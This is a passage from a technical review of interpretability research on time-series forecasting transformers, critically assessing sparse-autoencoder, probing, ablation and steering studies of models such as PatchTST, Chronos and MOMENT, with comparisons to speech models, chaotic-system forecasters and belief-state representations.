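Finding a concept first in layer 15 shows where one model computed it, but a model with five wider layers might have computed it too. The question about cities is the best argument for depth, because the model can't look up a state's capital until it has identified the state. Suppose a model has to answer ten questions about the home states of 1,000 cities. Storing every answer takes 10,000 facts, while storing each city's state and ten facts about each of the 50 states takes only 1,500. The model needs fewer facts for the same reason as in artificial grammars, but it has to do the lookups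 in sequence, which takes at least two layers.

The example shows why depth saves storage, but depth isn't essential here, because a large enough shallow network could memorise the 10,000 answers. The example also doesn't justify using dozens of layers. Even on Garnier-Brun and colleagues' four-level grammar, three layers did about as well as four.

To settle the question for real text or images, researchers would need to compare deep and shallow models with equal parameter counts and training data, then intervene on the concepts that only the deep models represent. Das and colleagues compared such models on short stories, but they did not look for particular concepts inside them.

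## What the middle layers of forecasting models hold

Researchers have applied the same probes, sparse autoencoders and ablations to forecasting models, with conflicting results. In a small PatchTST trained on one dataset at a time, a larger autoencoder dictionary found almost nothing that a small one had missed. In Chronos, which Amazon pretrained on many kinds of series, the kinds of features that autoencoders found seemed to change from early layers to late ones. In both cases, the main claim is stronger than the numbers support.

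### One narrow layer of PatchTST

Yıldırım mainly tested whether PatchTST relies on superposition. Yıldırım first cut the model down to a single layer, with vectors of 16 numbers for the smallest datasets and 128 for electricity. Yıldırım zeroed the feed-forward network only as a preliminary check that it had an effect.

The forecasts got slightly worse, with an MSE on average about 3.5% higher than the published results for a three-layer PatchTST over seven datasets and four forecast lengths. The errors were nearly identical to PatchTST's on weather and electricity, but 5% to 8% higher on traffic and 16% higher on one ETT dataset 336 steps ahead. Yıldırım attributes the larger gaps to a lack of tuning for each dataset, though the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of depth. The small model still beat DLinear's published scores 96 steps ahead on weather, electricity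 and traffic.

Yıldırım then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations inside the feed-forward network, using dictionaries with half to four times as many features as there were activations. If the network packed many features into few dimensions, a larger dictionary should separate them and preserve the forecast better. The larger dictionaries did rebuild the activations more accurately, but when Yıldırım fed the rebuilt activations back into the model, the forecast errors with the largest and smallest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% on average.

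The best illustration is the electricity forecasts 96 hours ahead, where zeroing the activations more than doubled the error. Replacing them with the output of the smallest autoencoder, which had 128 features and used two or three per patch, raised the error by 3.3%. An autoencoder with 1,024 features raised it by 2.9%.

The autoencoders were so sparse, however, that a larger dictionary had little chance to help. On traffic 336 hours ahead, the smallest one used 0.3 features per patch on average, so at least 70% of patches activated no feature and received the same fixed vector. The forecast error still rose by only 3%, compared with 12% when the activations were set to zero. If that fixed vector is the learned offset that such autoencoders usually have, much of what the feed-forward network adds may be identical for every patch. Replacing the activations with their average would have tested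 this. Yıldırım varied the sparsity penalty but reported only its effect on the number of active features, not on the forecasts.

Another test multiplied the ten most active features by five. The forecast moved by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the series, and never by more than 0.061. These shifts are small compared with the variation in the series, but less so compared with the model's errors. For electricity 96 hours ahead, the shift was 0.045 and the average absolute error was 0.226. Without a control, such as amplifying random directions, it is hard to tell what would count as a large shift.

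In the biggest dictionaries, up to 66% of features never fired on traffic data, compared with at most 7% elsewhere. Yıldırım also describes large parts of these dictionaries as inactive, which is true only for traffic.

Yıldırım concludes only that competitive forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition, and the results support this. The results can't show how representations build up with depth, because the model has one layer. Yıldırım trained each model once and did not examine the attention heads or the vectors that pass between components.

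### Other features in PatchTST

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, did find features in PatchTST that its forecasts depend on. Their autoencoder has one dictionary that all variables share and a small private dictionary for each variable. It also discourages features from switching on and off between neighbouring patches that look alike. An ordinary sparsity penalty shrinks every activation, which would make a steep slope look shallower than it is, so Liu and Xie separate a feature's presence from its strength:

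$$z=\mathbf{1}[g(h)>0]\odot m(h)$$

Here h is a patch's vector, g determines which features are present, and m sets their strength. The penalty applies only to g.

On three ETT datasets and the weather data, this autoencoder rebuilt PatchTST's vectors more accurately than four standard designs. In a case study on ETTh1, two shared features tracked how steep a patch was, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72, and two private features tracked how much their variable fluctuated, with correlations of 0.60. Liu and Xie then removed selected features and compared the effect with that of removing control features that were active about as often but less related to any measurable pattern. Removing the shared features changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the controls. For private features, the ratio was 3.0 on ETTh1 but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two datasets.

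This is better evidence of use than Yıldırım's amplification test because it has a control. The difference between the two studies may also be partly due to sparsity. Liu and Xie's autoencoder used 200 to 250 features per patch, while Yıldırım's used ten or fewer, and the two were applied to different parts of the model.

The features are simple. A patch's slope is a weighted sum of its 16 readings, and its steepness takes one additional, nonlinear step. Both can be computed from a single patch, so neither is evidence that layers build on one another. Liu and Xie also trained autoencoders on the intermediate values of DLinear, and the best one had a reconstruction error of 0.0077, compared with 0.0134 for PatchTST. DLinear has no stack of layers, so an autoencoder's good fit alone isn't evidence of layered features.

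### A layered account of Chronos

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) makes the most detailed claim of a hierarchy. It studies Chronos-T5-Large, a model with 710 million parameters, 24 layers that read the history (the encoder) and 24 that produce the forecast (the decoder). Mishra trained autoencoders at six points in the model, each with 8,192 features, of which at most 64 could be active on a token. Mishra then ran the model on synthetic series with known trends, cycles, jumps and noise, and labeled each feature with the property that correlated best with its activity. Features with only weak correlations got no label.

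| | Sixth encoder layer | Twelfth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a label | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Features in use | 4.8% | 23.3% | 54.0% |
| High or low frequency | 107 | 91 to 100 | 1,124 |
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 |
| Upward jump | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 |
| Downward jump | 46 | under 10 | 210 |

Mishra interprets this to mean that frequency features come first, detectors of sudden change in the middle, and a broad mix of concepts last. Only 17.2% of features across all six points received a label.

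Frequency features make up 26% of the labelled features in the sixth layer, though that is only 107 features, and 23% in the last encoder layer, so they are not especially concentrated in earlier layers. The share of features with a label rises and falls almost exactly with the share in use, so the last layer may look richer mainly because its autoencoder used more of its dictionary.

The middle layer has 1,024 supposed detectors for upward jumps but fewer than ten for downward jumps. A layer that detected change in general should have many of both. Many of these features may respond only to high readings, which are common after an upward jump, though Mishra's tests can't show whether they do.

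### What removing a feature measured

To test whether the features matter, Mishra set them to zero one at a time, rebuilt the layer's vectors from the rest, put those vectors back into the model, and compared its forecast error (CRPS) with the original model's. All 392 removals raised the error. Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested.

But the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors imperfectly even when nothing is missing. The measured change for feature j therefore has two parts:

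$$\Delta_j=\big(\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{without }j}-\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt}}\big)+\big(\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt}}-\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Only the first bracket depends on the feature. The second is the same for every feature in a layer.

In the largest run, Mishra removed 200 features from the last encoder layer, one at a time. Each removal raised the CRPS by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two hundred features are unlikely to matter almost equally, and when Mishra removed all of them together, the CRPS went from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature had carried enough information to account for a rise of 2.37, removing them all should have made the forecasts much worse. The most likely explanation is that nearly all of the rise comes from rebuilding the vectors, and that the individual features contribute next to nothing. This is an inference, because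 Mishra doesn't report a score for rebuilt vectors with nothing removed. If it is right, the higher CRPS after every removal is not evidence that every feature matters.

In a smaller run, removing 64 of the last layer's features together improved the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help forecast other kinds of series but interfere on ETT data, the only data in the ablation tests. But the improvement disappeared in the larger run, which used four times as many windows and twice as many sampled forecasts per window, so it may have been noise.

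The objection is weaker for the middle layer. Removing its most important feature raised the CRPS by 38.61, about 30 times the median increase, and removing 64 features together raised it from 2.61 to 25.32. A constant reconstruction error can't produce differences like these. The size of the individual effects is still uncertain, because removing all 64 features raised the CRPS less than removing the most important one alone.

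Two other groups have reported sparse features in pretrained forecasters. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* describes features that match coherent temporal patterns in a model that Yıldırım identifies as Chronos-2. *TimeSAE* studied MOMENT, a model that learned by filling in missing stretches of series. The autoencoder reproduced 79% of the variation in MOMENT's vectors with 99.9% of its features switched off. Raising or lowering single features changed the output in predictable ways. The 21% it failed to reproduce may matter to the forecast, as the part missing in Chronos probably did.

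### What probes can read, and from which layer

Probes avoid the rebuilding problem because they don't change the model. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) generated seven kinds of synthetic series, including trends, jumps, random walks, sums of cycles and series whose variance changes partway through. They trained linear probes on each layer of Chronos and MOMENT to recover the number that defined each series, such as the slope of a trend.

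Probes could recover most of these numbers by the second layer and then stopped improving, though changes in variance became easier to read in later layers. Probes had the most trouble with the frequencies in a sum of cycles and with cycles that speed up and slow down. When Pandey and colleagues shortened the input, the deeper layers lost more than the early ones, which suggests that deeper layers rely on longer stretches of history.

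This is a rough layered order, but some of the early concepts need no layers. A trend's slope is a weighted sum of the readings, so a linear probe on the raw series would recover it. The coefficient of an autoregressive series, which probes could also read early, is a better candidate for a useful intermediate representation, because calculating it involves products of neighbouring readings. Detecting a change in variance requires squaring the readings and comparing one stretch with another, so it makes sense that probes could read it only in later layers. Pandey and colleagues compared layers with one another, not with the raw series or an untrained network, so how much the early layers contribute remains unclear.

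They also tested series that combine two concepts, such as a trend plus a cycle, and got mixed results. When they trained probes on single concepts and applied them to the combined series, accuracy fell, which they attribute to interference between the concepts. They give no figures for this in the main results. They also added the vectors for two single concepts and compared the sum with the vector for the combined series. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was close to 1 in most layers. The exception they single out is a cycle combined with a jump.

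High cosine similarity is weak evidence of composition, because vectors inside a network often share a large common part. Suppose a trend has the vector (10, 1, 0), a cycle has (10, 0, 1), and their mixture has (10, −1, 0), which reverses the sign of the trend component and omits the cycle. The sum of the first two, (20, 1, 1), still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the mixture. The probe-transfer test doesn't have this weakness, so the reported decline in accuracy probably deserves more weight.

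### Steering a forecast

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether the forecasts of MOMENT and Chronos depend on the concepts that probes can detect. They recorded each layer's vectors for many flat series and sine waves, and subtracted the typical flat vectors from the typical wave vectors. When they added the difference while the model processed a new flat series, the output became periodic. Adding another such difference produced an upward trend, and adding a mixture of the two produced a rising wave. On heartbeat recordings, the same method turned normal beats into ones that a classifier labelled abnormal.

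The forecasts clearly depend on these vectors, but it is less certain that the vectors represent periodicity as such. Changing a single token was not enough, so the researchers had to add the difference at every token. Each position received its own vector, so the intervention may have inserted a particular wave position by position without changing any general concept of a cycle.

Wiliński and colleagues also located where in MOMENT concepts become easy to separate. Separating waves from flat series required tokens from the whole input, while separating rising trends from falling ones required only the first and last patches. They found no layer that separated large waves from small ones, perhaps because the model rescales every input before processing it.

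### The shape of the vectors

The geometry of the vectors can be studied without choosing concepts in advance. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates needed to locate each vector within the set, even if the set is curved. Patches cut from one clean daily cycle differ only in the time of day at which they start, so they lie on a closed loop with an intrinsic dimension of 1. Numerical rank instead counts the directions that the set spans. The loop spans two, and a feed-forward network could bend it through many more while its intrinsic dimension stayed at 1.

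Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* that, in both protein and image transformers, the intrinsic dimension of the representations rose in the first layers and then fell sharply in the middle ones. The meaningful structure of the data, such as which images belong together, was clearest at the end of that first peak.

*Analyzing Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting via Manifold Learning* (2024) looked for the same pattern in two forecasting transformers, Autoformer and FEDformer, and found a different one. On the traffic data, the intrinsic dimension of the 512-number vectors was between about 1 and 8. It stayed flat or fell through the encoder and rose in the decoder, with no early expansion. Models whose final vectors lay on a less sharply curved surface made smaller errors. The intrinsic-dimension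 profiles settled within about five passes through the training data.

Small tokens can't explain the low dimension here, because these two models put all 862 sensors into each token. Traffic probably rises and falls together across the roads, which would leave only a few independent quantities to describe. But DLinear beat both models on this dataset, so the profile may also be flat because these transformers learned little, and it may not be flat for PatchTST or pretrained forecasters.

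### Removing layers and heads

In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) removed layers from five pretrained forecasters by zeroing what each layer adds to its input. They ran most of the tests on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 144,000 series. Because Chronos is slow, they tested it on simulated chaotic systems instead.

In all five models, the middle layers mattered least and the first and last layers most. In TimesFM 2.5, Google's 20-layer model, removing every attention head from one middle layer left the error almost unchanged on nearly every dataset, while removing them from the first layer raised it by at least 25%.

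The researchers then removed many heads at once, sometimes along with whole feed-forward networks (FFNs). Toto, in the table, is a forecasting model from the software company Datadog.

| Model | Heads removed | FFNs removed | Change in MASE | Change in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | +6.1% | +5.9% |
| Toto | 29% | 0 | +3.5% | +3.6% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 | +8.5% | +8.7% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | +10.1% | +10.0% |
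| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | +4.2% | +0.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | +10.7% | +6.4% |

So removing more than a quarter of the models' heads can worsen their forecasts by about 6% or less on average. These averages understate the damage a little, because Bao and colleagues used GIFT-Eval both to choose which parts to remove and to measure the effect. For TimesFM, the error rose by 5% or more on at least 52 of the 97 test sets. Removing the same number of heads at random from TimesFM could destroy the forecast.

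Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half of its feed-forward networks, whereas Toto was sensitive to losing even a few.

The researchers applied Chronos's output step to the vectors after each decoder layer, which gives the forecast the model would make if it stopped there. The first layer's forecast already had the basic shape of the final one. Forecasts from early layers also included implausible paths, some of which did not connect to the end of the history. The middle layers made similar updates and left the forecast more uncertain, and the last layer narrowed it to one path. This looks more like revising a guess repeatedly than assembling parts into a whole.

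Wiliński and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing layers. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Each row of X holds one input's centred vector in one layer, the matching row of Y holds its centred vector in the other, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the large versions of MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai, long runs of neighbouring layers were nearly identical by this measure. CKA can miss differences between layers that share a strong direction. If two layers share a direction with a singular value of 10, and each also has an unrelated direction with a singular value of 1, their CKA is 0.9999.

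Pruning is a better test of what the middle layers contribute. Researchers kept only the first and last layer of each run of similar layers in MOMENT, then fine-tuned the shortened model on each dataset. Its error was within about 3% of the full model's on five of six datasets and 9% lower on the sixth, and it used less than half the memory. Without fine-tuning, some pruned versions performed much worse. The removed layers therefore contributed something to the original model, but the remaining layers could learn to replace it.

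### Heads that copy the past

Most of the heads that Bao and colleagues could remove spread their attention widely. The important ones were often "sharp", with almost all their weight on a few past moments. To explain the difference, they treated attention as kernel regression, the statistical name for averaging what followed similar past moments. If all keys have the same length, the softmax weight on past moment i is proportional to

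$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where q is the query, k_i is the key and d is the length of each. Keys don't all have the same length in practice, so the researchers also derived how a head's matrices control the sharpness.

That led to a way of choosing heads without running any data through the model. Multiplying a head's query matrix by its key matrix gives a single matrix M, whose stable rank is

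$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

If the singular values are 4, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 18/16, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates. If they are 2, 2 and 2, it is 3. Bao and colleagues argue that low-rank heads can specialise in a few patterns, while high-rank heads often just smooth the history. In several of the most dispensable layers, removing high-rank heads first did the least harm, but there was no consistent trend across the full depth of the models.

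Sharp heads account for context parroting, in which these forecasters repeat a stretch of their input exactly. In Chronos, the attention weights of sharp heads formed a diagonal band, so each step of the forecast drew on the value a fixed number of steps earlier. Removing the diffuse heads left the copying intact, but removing a single sharp head could stop it.

Copying works well on a repeating series, and it may explain why Pandey and colleagues' probes recovered frequency poorly from Chronos. A model that finds the matching point in the last cycle and copies what followed doesn't need to compute the cycle's length. This explanation is an inference that neither study tested.

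### Language models lose layers too

Bao and colleagues argue that pretrained forecasters are a wholly different setting from language models. Redundancy alone doesn't establish this, because the studies they review found plenty of it in language models too. In 2019, Michel and others removed a large share of a language transformer's attention heads with little loss in performance, leaving only one in some layers. In 2023, McGrath and others found that when they removed heads from one layer, heads in later layers compensated.

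Bao and colleagues report that Sanyal and others (2025) built smaller language models from selected layers of large ones, and that the smaller models could match or surpass the originals after further training. Gupta and others (2025) found that language models make rough statistical guesses at the next word in early layers and refine them in later ones, which is close to what the Chronos decoder does. Geiping and others (2025) built a language model that runs one small block of layers repeatedly instead of using a long stack.

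So one would expect dispensable middle layers in any transformer whose layers add small corrections to a shared vector, not only in those trained on time series. The comparison is also loose, because Sanyal and others retrained their smaller models, whereas Bao and colleagues removed parts of trained models and did not run the same tests on a language model.

Yu and colleagues' compression of Chronos and T5 is the closest like-for-like comparison, since the two models share an architecture. It showed that their attention matrices needed different numbers of directions, but it did not show that T5 needed more of its layers.

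### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Model | Training data | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yıldırım | PatchTST, one layer | one dataset per model | forecast error as the dictionary grows |
| Liu and Xie | PatchTST | one dataset per model | forecast shift after removing a feature |
| Mishra | Chronos, 48 layers | many domains | labels and effects of single features |
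| Pandey and colleagues | Chronos and MOMENT | many domains | numbers that linear probes can recover |
| Bao and colleagues | five pretrained models | many domains | forecast error after removing parts |

The most important difference between these models is probably their training data. Electricity demand has the same daily and weekly cycles in every training example, so a PatchTST trained only on that data can store them in its final matrix. Chronos must infer each series' period, scale and smoothness from the input alone. Computing quantities such as an autoregressive coefficient as an intermediate step could therefore help it forecast, as in Wu and colleagues' proof about fitting a new series.

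A model's width affects what an autoencoder can find in it. Yıldırım's models for the ETT data have 32 feed-forward activations, while each layer of Chronos-T5-Large has vectors of 1,024 numbers, enough room for features that a given forecast doesn't use. Superposition should be most likely in narrow models, so its absence from Yıldırım's suggests that forecasting the ETT benchmarks requires few features.

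Pandey and colleagues looked for properties they had built into synthetic series, whether or not the model uses them. Yıldırım measured only the effect on forecasts, which would miss any feature that doesn't improve benchmark scores. Neither Mishra nor Pandey and colleagues report results for an untrained network, although sparse autoencoders can produce features that look interpretable even from a network with random weights.

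The two sides come close to agreeing in the one place their tasks overlap, the ETT family of datasets. Yıldırım found one narrow layer nearly sufficient on these datasets. Mishra labelled features on synthetic series but tested their effects on ETT. The last encoder layer of Chronos had by far the widest range of labelled features, and removing 200 of them together made no difference to the ETT forecasts.

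## Speech and physical signals as test cases

Numeric input might be what keeps forecasting transformers from forming the layered representations that language models form from words. Speech is a good test because a recording is a series of air-pressure measurements, but the speaker produced it by combining sounds into words and words into sentences. Simulated physical systems are a second test. Their data are also numeric and come from known equations, but those equations contain nothing like words or phrases.

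### How speech transformers train

Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, released in 2020, reads raw recordings of 16,000 readings a second. A stack of convolutional layers turns a recording into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer revises those vectors. Training is self-supervised, which means that it needs recordings but no transcripts. The procedure masks stretches of the sequence, and the model has to pick out the true content of each masked position from a set of distractors. The loss at masked position t is

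$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q)/\kappa)}$$

Here c_t is the transformer's output at that position, q_t encodes the masked sound, and the sum runs over q_t and the distractors. sim is cosine similarity, and κ is a constant. If κ is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9 for the true sound and 0.7 for a single distractor, the model gives the true sound a probability of 0.88.

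Knowing the word helps a model predict masked speech. If the mask covers the vowel in "cat", the consonants also fit "cut", "cot" and "kit", but the rest of the sentence may fit only one of these words. The objective therefore rewards a model for representing words, even though training includes no word labels.

### Which layers hold sounds and words

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) examined three pretrained versions of wav2vec 2.0 in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*. Two were trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, one with 12 transformer layers and one with 24. The third had 24 layers and was trained on 60,000 hours.

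To find which layers encode phones (single speech sounds, such as the vowel in "cat"), they sorted each layer's vectors into 500 clusters and measured the mutual information between a vector's cluster and its phone. For words, they used 5,000 clusters. They also used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly, to compare the vectors with two outside references. One was the energy in 80 frequency bands, which engineers have long used to describe sound, and the other was GloVe word vectors, which are learned from text alone.

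| Property | Where it peaks: 12 layers, 960 hours | Where it peaks: 24 layers, 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in frequency bands | first few layers | last convolutional layer to transformer layer 2 |
| Phones | layers 6–7 | layer 11, then 18–19 |
| Word identity | much as for phones | layers 12–18 |
| Word meaning | layers 7–8 | layers 14–16 |

Across the layers, the vectors represent sound, then phones, then words, then meaning, as the layered account predicts. In the later layers this order reverses, and the vectors become more like the input again. Pasad and colleagues attribute the reversal to the objective, which trains the model to identify a masked sound. In models trained further on transcripts, they found no reversal, and layers 19 to 24 held more information about words.

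The evidence for word meaning is the weakest. Of the layers tested, layer 15 of the largest model agreed best with people's judgements of which words are similar. It beat a comparison of spellings and a set of vectors based on how words sound, but it did worse than GloVe.

Layers 13 to 17 of the largest model held less information about phones than the surrounding layers, but the most information about words. The model trained on 960 hours showed no such dip. Since both models had 24 layers, Pasad and colleagues concluded that the extra data caused the dip. This is one pair of models, but it is rare evidence that more training data changes which level of description a layer holds, as well as the model's accuracy.

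Pasad and colleagues did not compare these models with untrained ones or edit the vectors to see whether the output changed to match. Their layer map suggested that the top layers were a poor starting point for transcription, so they reset up to three of them to random values before fine-tuning the 12-layer model. The share of wrong words fell from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of transcribed speech, but only from 11.3% to 10.9% with ten hours. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) extends this kind of mapping to prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech.

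So numeric input doesn't prevent a transformer from forming layered representations. But wav2vec 2.0 processes its input more before it reaches the transformer than a forecasting model does. Its convolutional layers learn features close to the engineers' frequency bands, whereas PatchTST multiplies each patch by a single matrix.

### Training on invented chaotic systems

A chaotic system follows exact rules, but any small error in measuring its state grows exponentially, so long forecasts fail. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, asked whether a transformer trained only on simulated chaos could forecast systems it had never met. They started from 129 published chaotic systems, changed their parameters at random, and joined pairs of them so that one drives the other:

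$$\dot{x}=f_a(x),\qquad \dot{y}=\kappa_b f_b(y)+\kappa_a f_a(x)$$

Here f_a and f_b are the two systems' equations, and the constants κ_a and κ_b put them on the same scale. About 20,000 new systems remained after discarding any combination that settled down, blew up or repeated itself. The test set consisted of 20 of the original 129 systems and all their descendants, about 9,300 systems in total.

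Panda extends PatchTST, uses the same patches of 16 readings, and has 21 million parameters. It adds products and sinusoids of the readings to each token, and it has a second kind of attention that compares variables. It reads 512 time steps and predicts the next 128, and it makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in. The table shows median errors on the unseen systems, as a percentage (sMAPE) and as an average absolute error. The Chronos scores combine ten sampled forecasts.

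| Model | sMAPE, 128 steps | sMAPE, 512 steps | Absolute error, 128 steps | Absolute error, 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 21 million parameters | 27.6 | 46.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Chronos, 20 million, fine-tuned on the same systems | 29.7 | 48.3 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Chronos, 200 million, not fine-tuned | 36.4 | 53.8 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning let a small Chronos model achieve a lower percentage error (sMAPE) than one ten times its size, which means much of the gain came from the data rather than Panda's design. At 512 steps, Panda and the fine-tuned Chronos differed statistically significantly in absolute error but not in sMAPE.

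Panda also forecast real recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and networks of 28 electronic oscillators better than the fine-tuned Chronos did. In the electronic networks, its advantage grew as the experimenters coupled the oscillators more strongly. Removing the attention between variables made Panda clearly worse. But Chen and colleagues found that links between variables added little on the standard forecasting benchmarks, so attention may look dispensable there partly because the variables depend so weakly on one another.

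The model had trained only on systems with a few variables, but it also transferred to two problems in which a whole field changes over space and time, a flame front and the swirling flow behind a cylinder.

Lai and colleagues built eight training sets with the same total number of time steps but different numbers of systems, to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. The sets ranged from about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each to 156 systems with 128 trajectories each, started from different points. Error on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of training systems rose. Going by this result, a general forecaster would gain less from more years of the same electricity data than from new kinds of series.

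Panda's long forecasts are less impressive because they eventually drift towards the average. Lai and colleagues measured how much the set of states in a forecast differs from the true set. Panda led at 512 steps by their main method but fell slightly behind the fine-tuned Chronos by 3,072, and it was behind at every length by an alternative method. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Panda accurately forecast several cycles of a simulated food chain but could not reliably detect the chain's collapse.

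None of this shows layered abstraction. In a chaotic system the present state determines the next one, and there are no larger units to assemble. Lai and colleagues found that attention maps often linked distant moments instead of neighbouring ones, but did not test what each layer represents.

### Recovering what a sensor misses

Many measured series show only part of a system's state. Duthé and colleagues tested one-layer transformers on this problem with the Van der Pol oscillator, a simulated system whose position and velocity together determine its future. Given both, a feed-forward network that used only the latest reading did as well as a transformer. Given position alone, the feed-forward network could not distinguish rising from falling motion, and a transformer that used five past positions had a much lower error.

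Most of that gap comes from access to past readings. A polynomial regression on past readings did about as well as a transformer without position encodings, though worse than one with them. The transformer's attention produced two different outputs for the same physical position, depending on the phase of the swing. It therefore represented something the sensor did not record, but the representation is simple, because the difference between the last two physical positions gives a good estimate of velocity.

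Duthé and colleagues' hardest case resembles a series with a hidden regime. Water flowing past a cylinder sheds swirls in a regular cycle, and the cycle's shape depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the flow's momentum with its viscosity. They trained a transformer on the velocity at one point, across many Reynolds numbers, without giving it the number. Its one-step forecasts were accurate, but the cycles for different Reynolds numbers overlapped in its internal vectors. When they used those vectors to reconstruct the whole flow, the error was about 70 times higher than with a model that received the Reynolds number as an input. A forecaster can therefore predict the next reading well without clearly identifying the regime. They tested only one-layer models, so deeper ones might separate the regimes better.

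ODEFormer, a transformer with 86 million parameters, reads points from a curve and writes a differential equation that could have produced it. When researchers gave it S-shaped growth curves, an attention head in an early layer concentrated on the steep part of the curve, a pattern resembling a numerical derivative. But a model could locate the steep part without calculating any derivative, and linear probes could recover the moment of fastest growth but not the rate itself. The researchers also guessed that ODEFormer works out a linear system's eigenvalues, which determine its behaviour, before writing the equation. Probes recovered the equation's coefficients better than its eigenvalues, which counts against that guess.

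### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process is the simplest model of a series with regimes. A hidden state changes at random with fixed probabilities, and each observation depends on the current state. Suppose a factory is either busy or idle and stays as it is from one hour to the next 90% of the time. Its electricity load is high in 80% of busy hours and 20% of idle ones. If b is the probability that the factory is busy, the best estimate after a high load is

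$$b'=\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b+0.2\,(1-b)}$$

and an hour later, before the next reading, it is 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′). Starting from 0.5, one high load raises the estimate to 0.8. It slips to 0.74 over the next hour, and a second high load raises it to 0.92. The chance of a high load in the hour after that is then about 70%, compared with 50% for someone who ignores the history. Researchers call this running probability a belief state. It is a good candidate for a useful intermediate representation, since the best forecast depends on it and, because of the division, no weighted sum of the readings gives it exactly.

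In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol from such processes. One process had three hidden states, so each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's last layer reproduced the fractal closely. A map fitted after shuffling which belief belonged to which input sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone could not have created the pattern.

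In a second process, every third symbol shows whether the previous two random symbols differ. The symbols seen so far can lead to 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently, although the pattern could be read only from all layers together, not from the last layer alone. Distances between the transformer's vectors matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

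Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this. Exact updating goes one step at a time, but attention handles all past symbols at once. In their account, attention adds up a separate correction for each symbol:

$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big]$$

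Here S_d is the hidden state at position d and z_s is the symbol at position s. In the factory example, the latest high load adds 0.3 and one from an hour earlier adds 0.24, which gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.24 = 1.04. A probability can't exceed 1, and the exact answer is 0.92. The trained models worked in the same two steps. After attention, the vectors formed a fractal that differed from the true beliefs, and the feed-forward network then turned it into a close match.

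More training brings the representation closer to the ideal, up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps on fresh data. The error in reading beliefs from their vectors fell smoothly alongside the forecast error. One model that trained ten times longer stopped improving, and its error in reading beliefs rose slightly. Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation between the two errors.

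A transformer's accuracy also depends on the length of its training sequences. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols came within 0.000075 bits of the uncertainty given by exact Bayesian updating. On sequences of 50 symbols, the gap was 0.029 bits, which is almost 400 times larger but still small.

### How clearly the observations show the state

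When a linear probe can read beliefs about a hidden state from a transformer's activations, training may have contributed little to them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and six symbols, varying only how clearly the symbols revealed the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs no better from the trained transformers than from untrained ones, and a probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well.

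A stricter test sorted the vectors into four clusters, treated the clusters as hidden states, and compared the transitions between them with the true transition probabilities. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| How clearly symbols show the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

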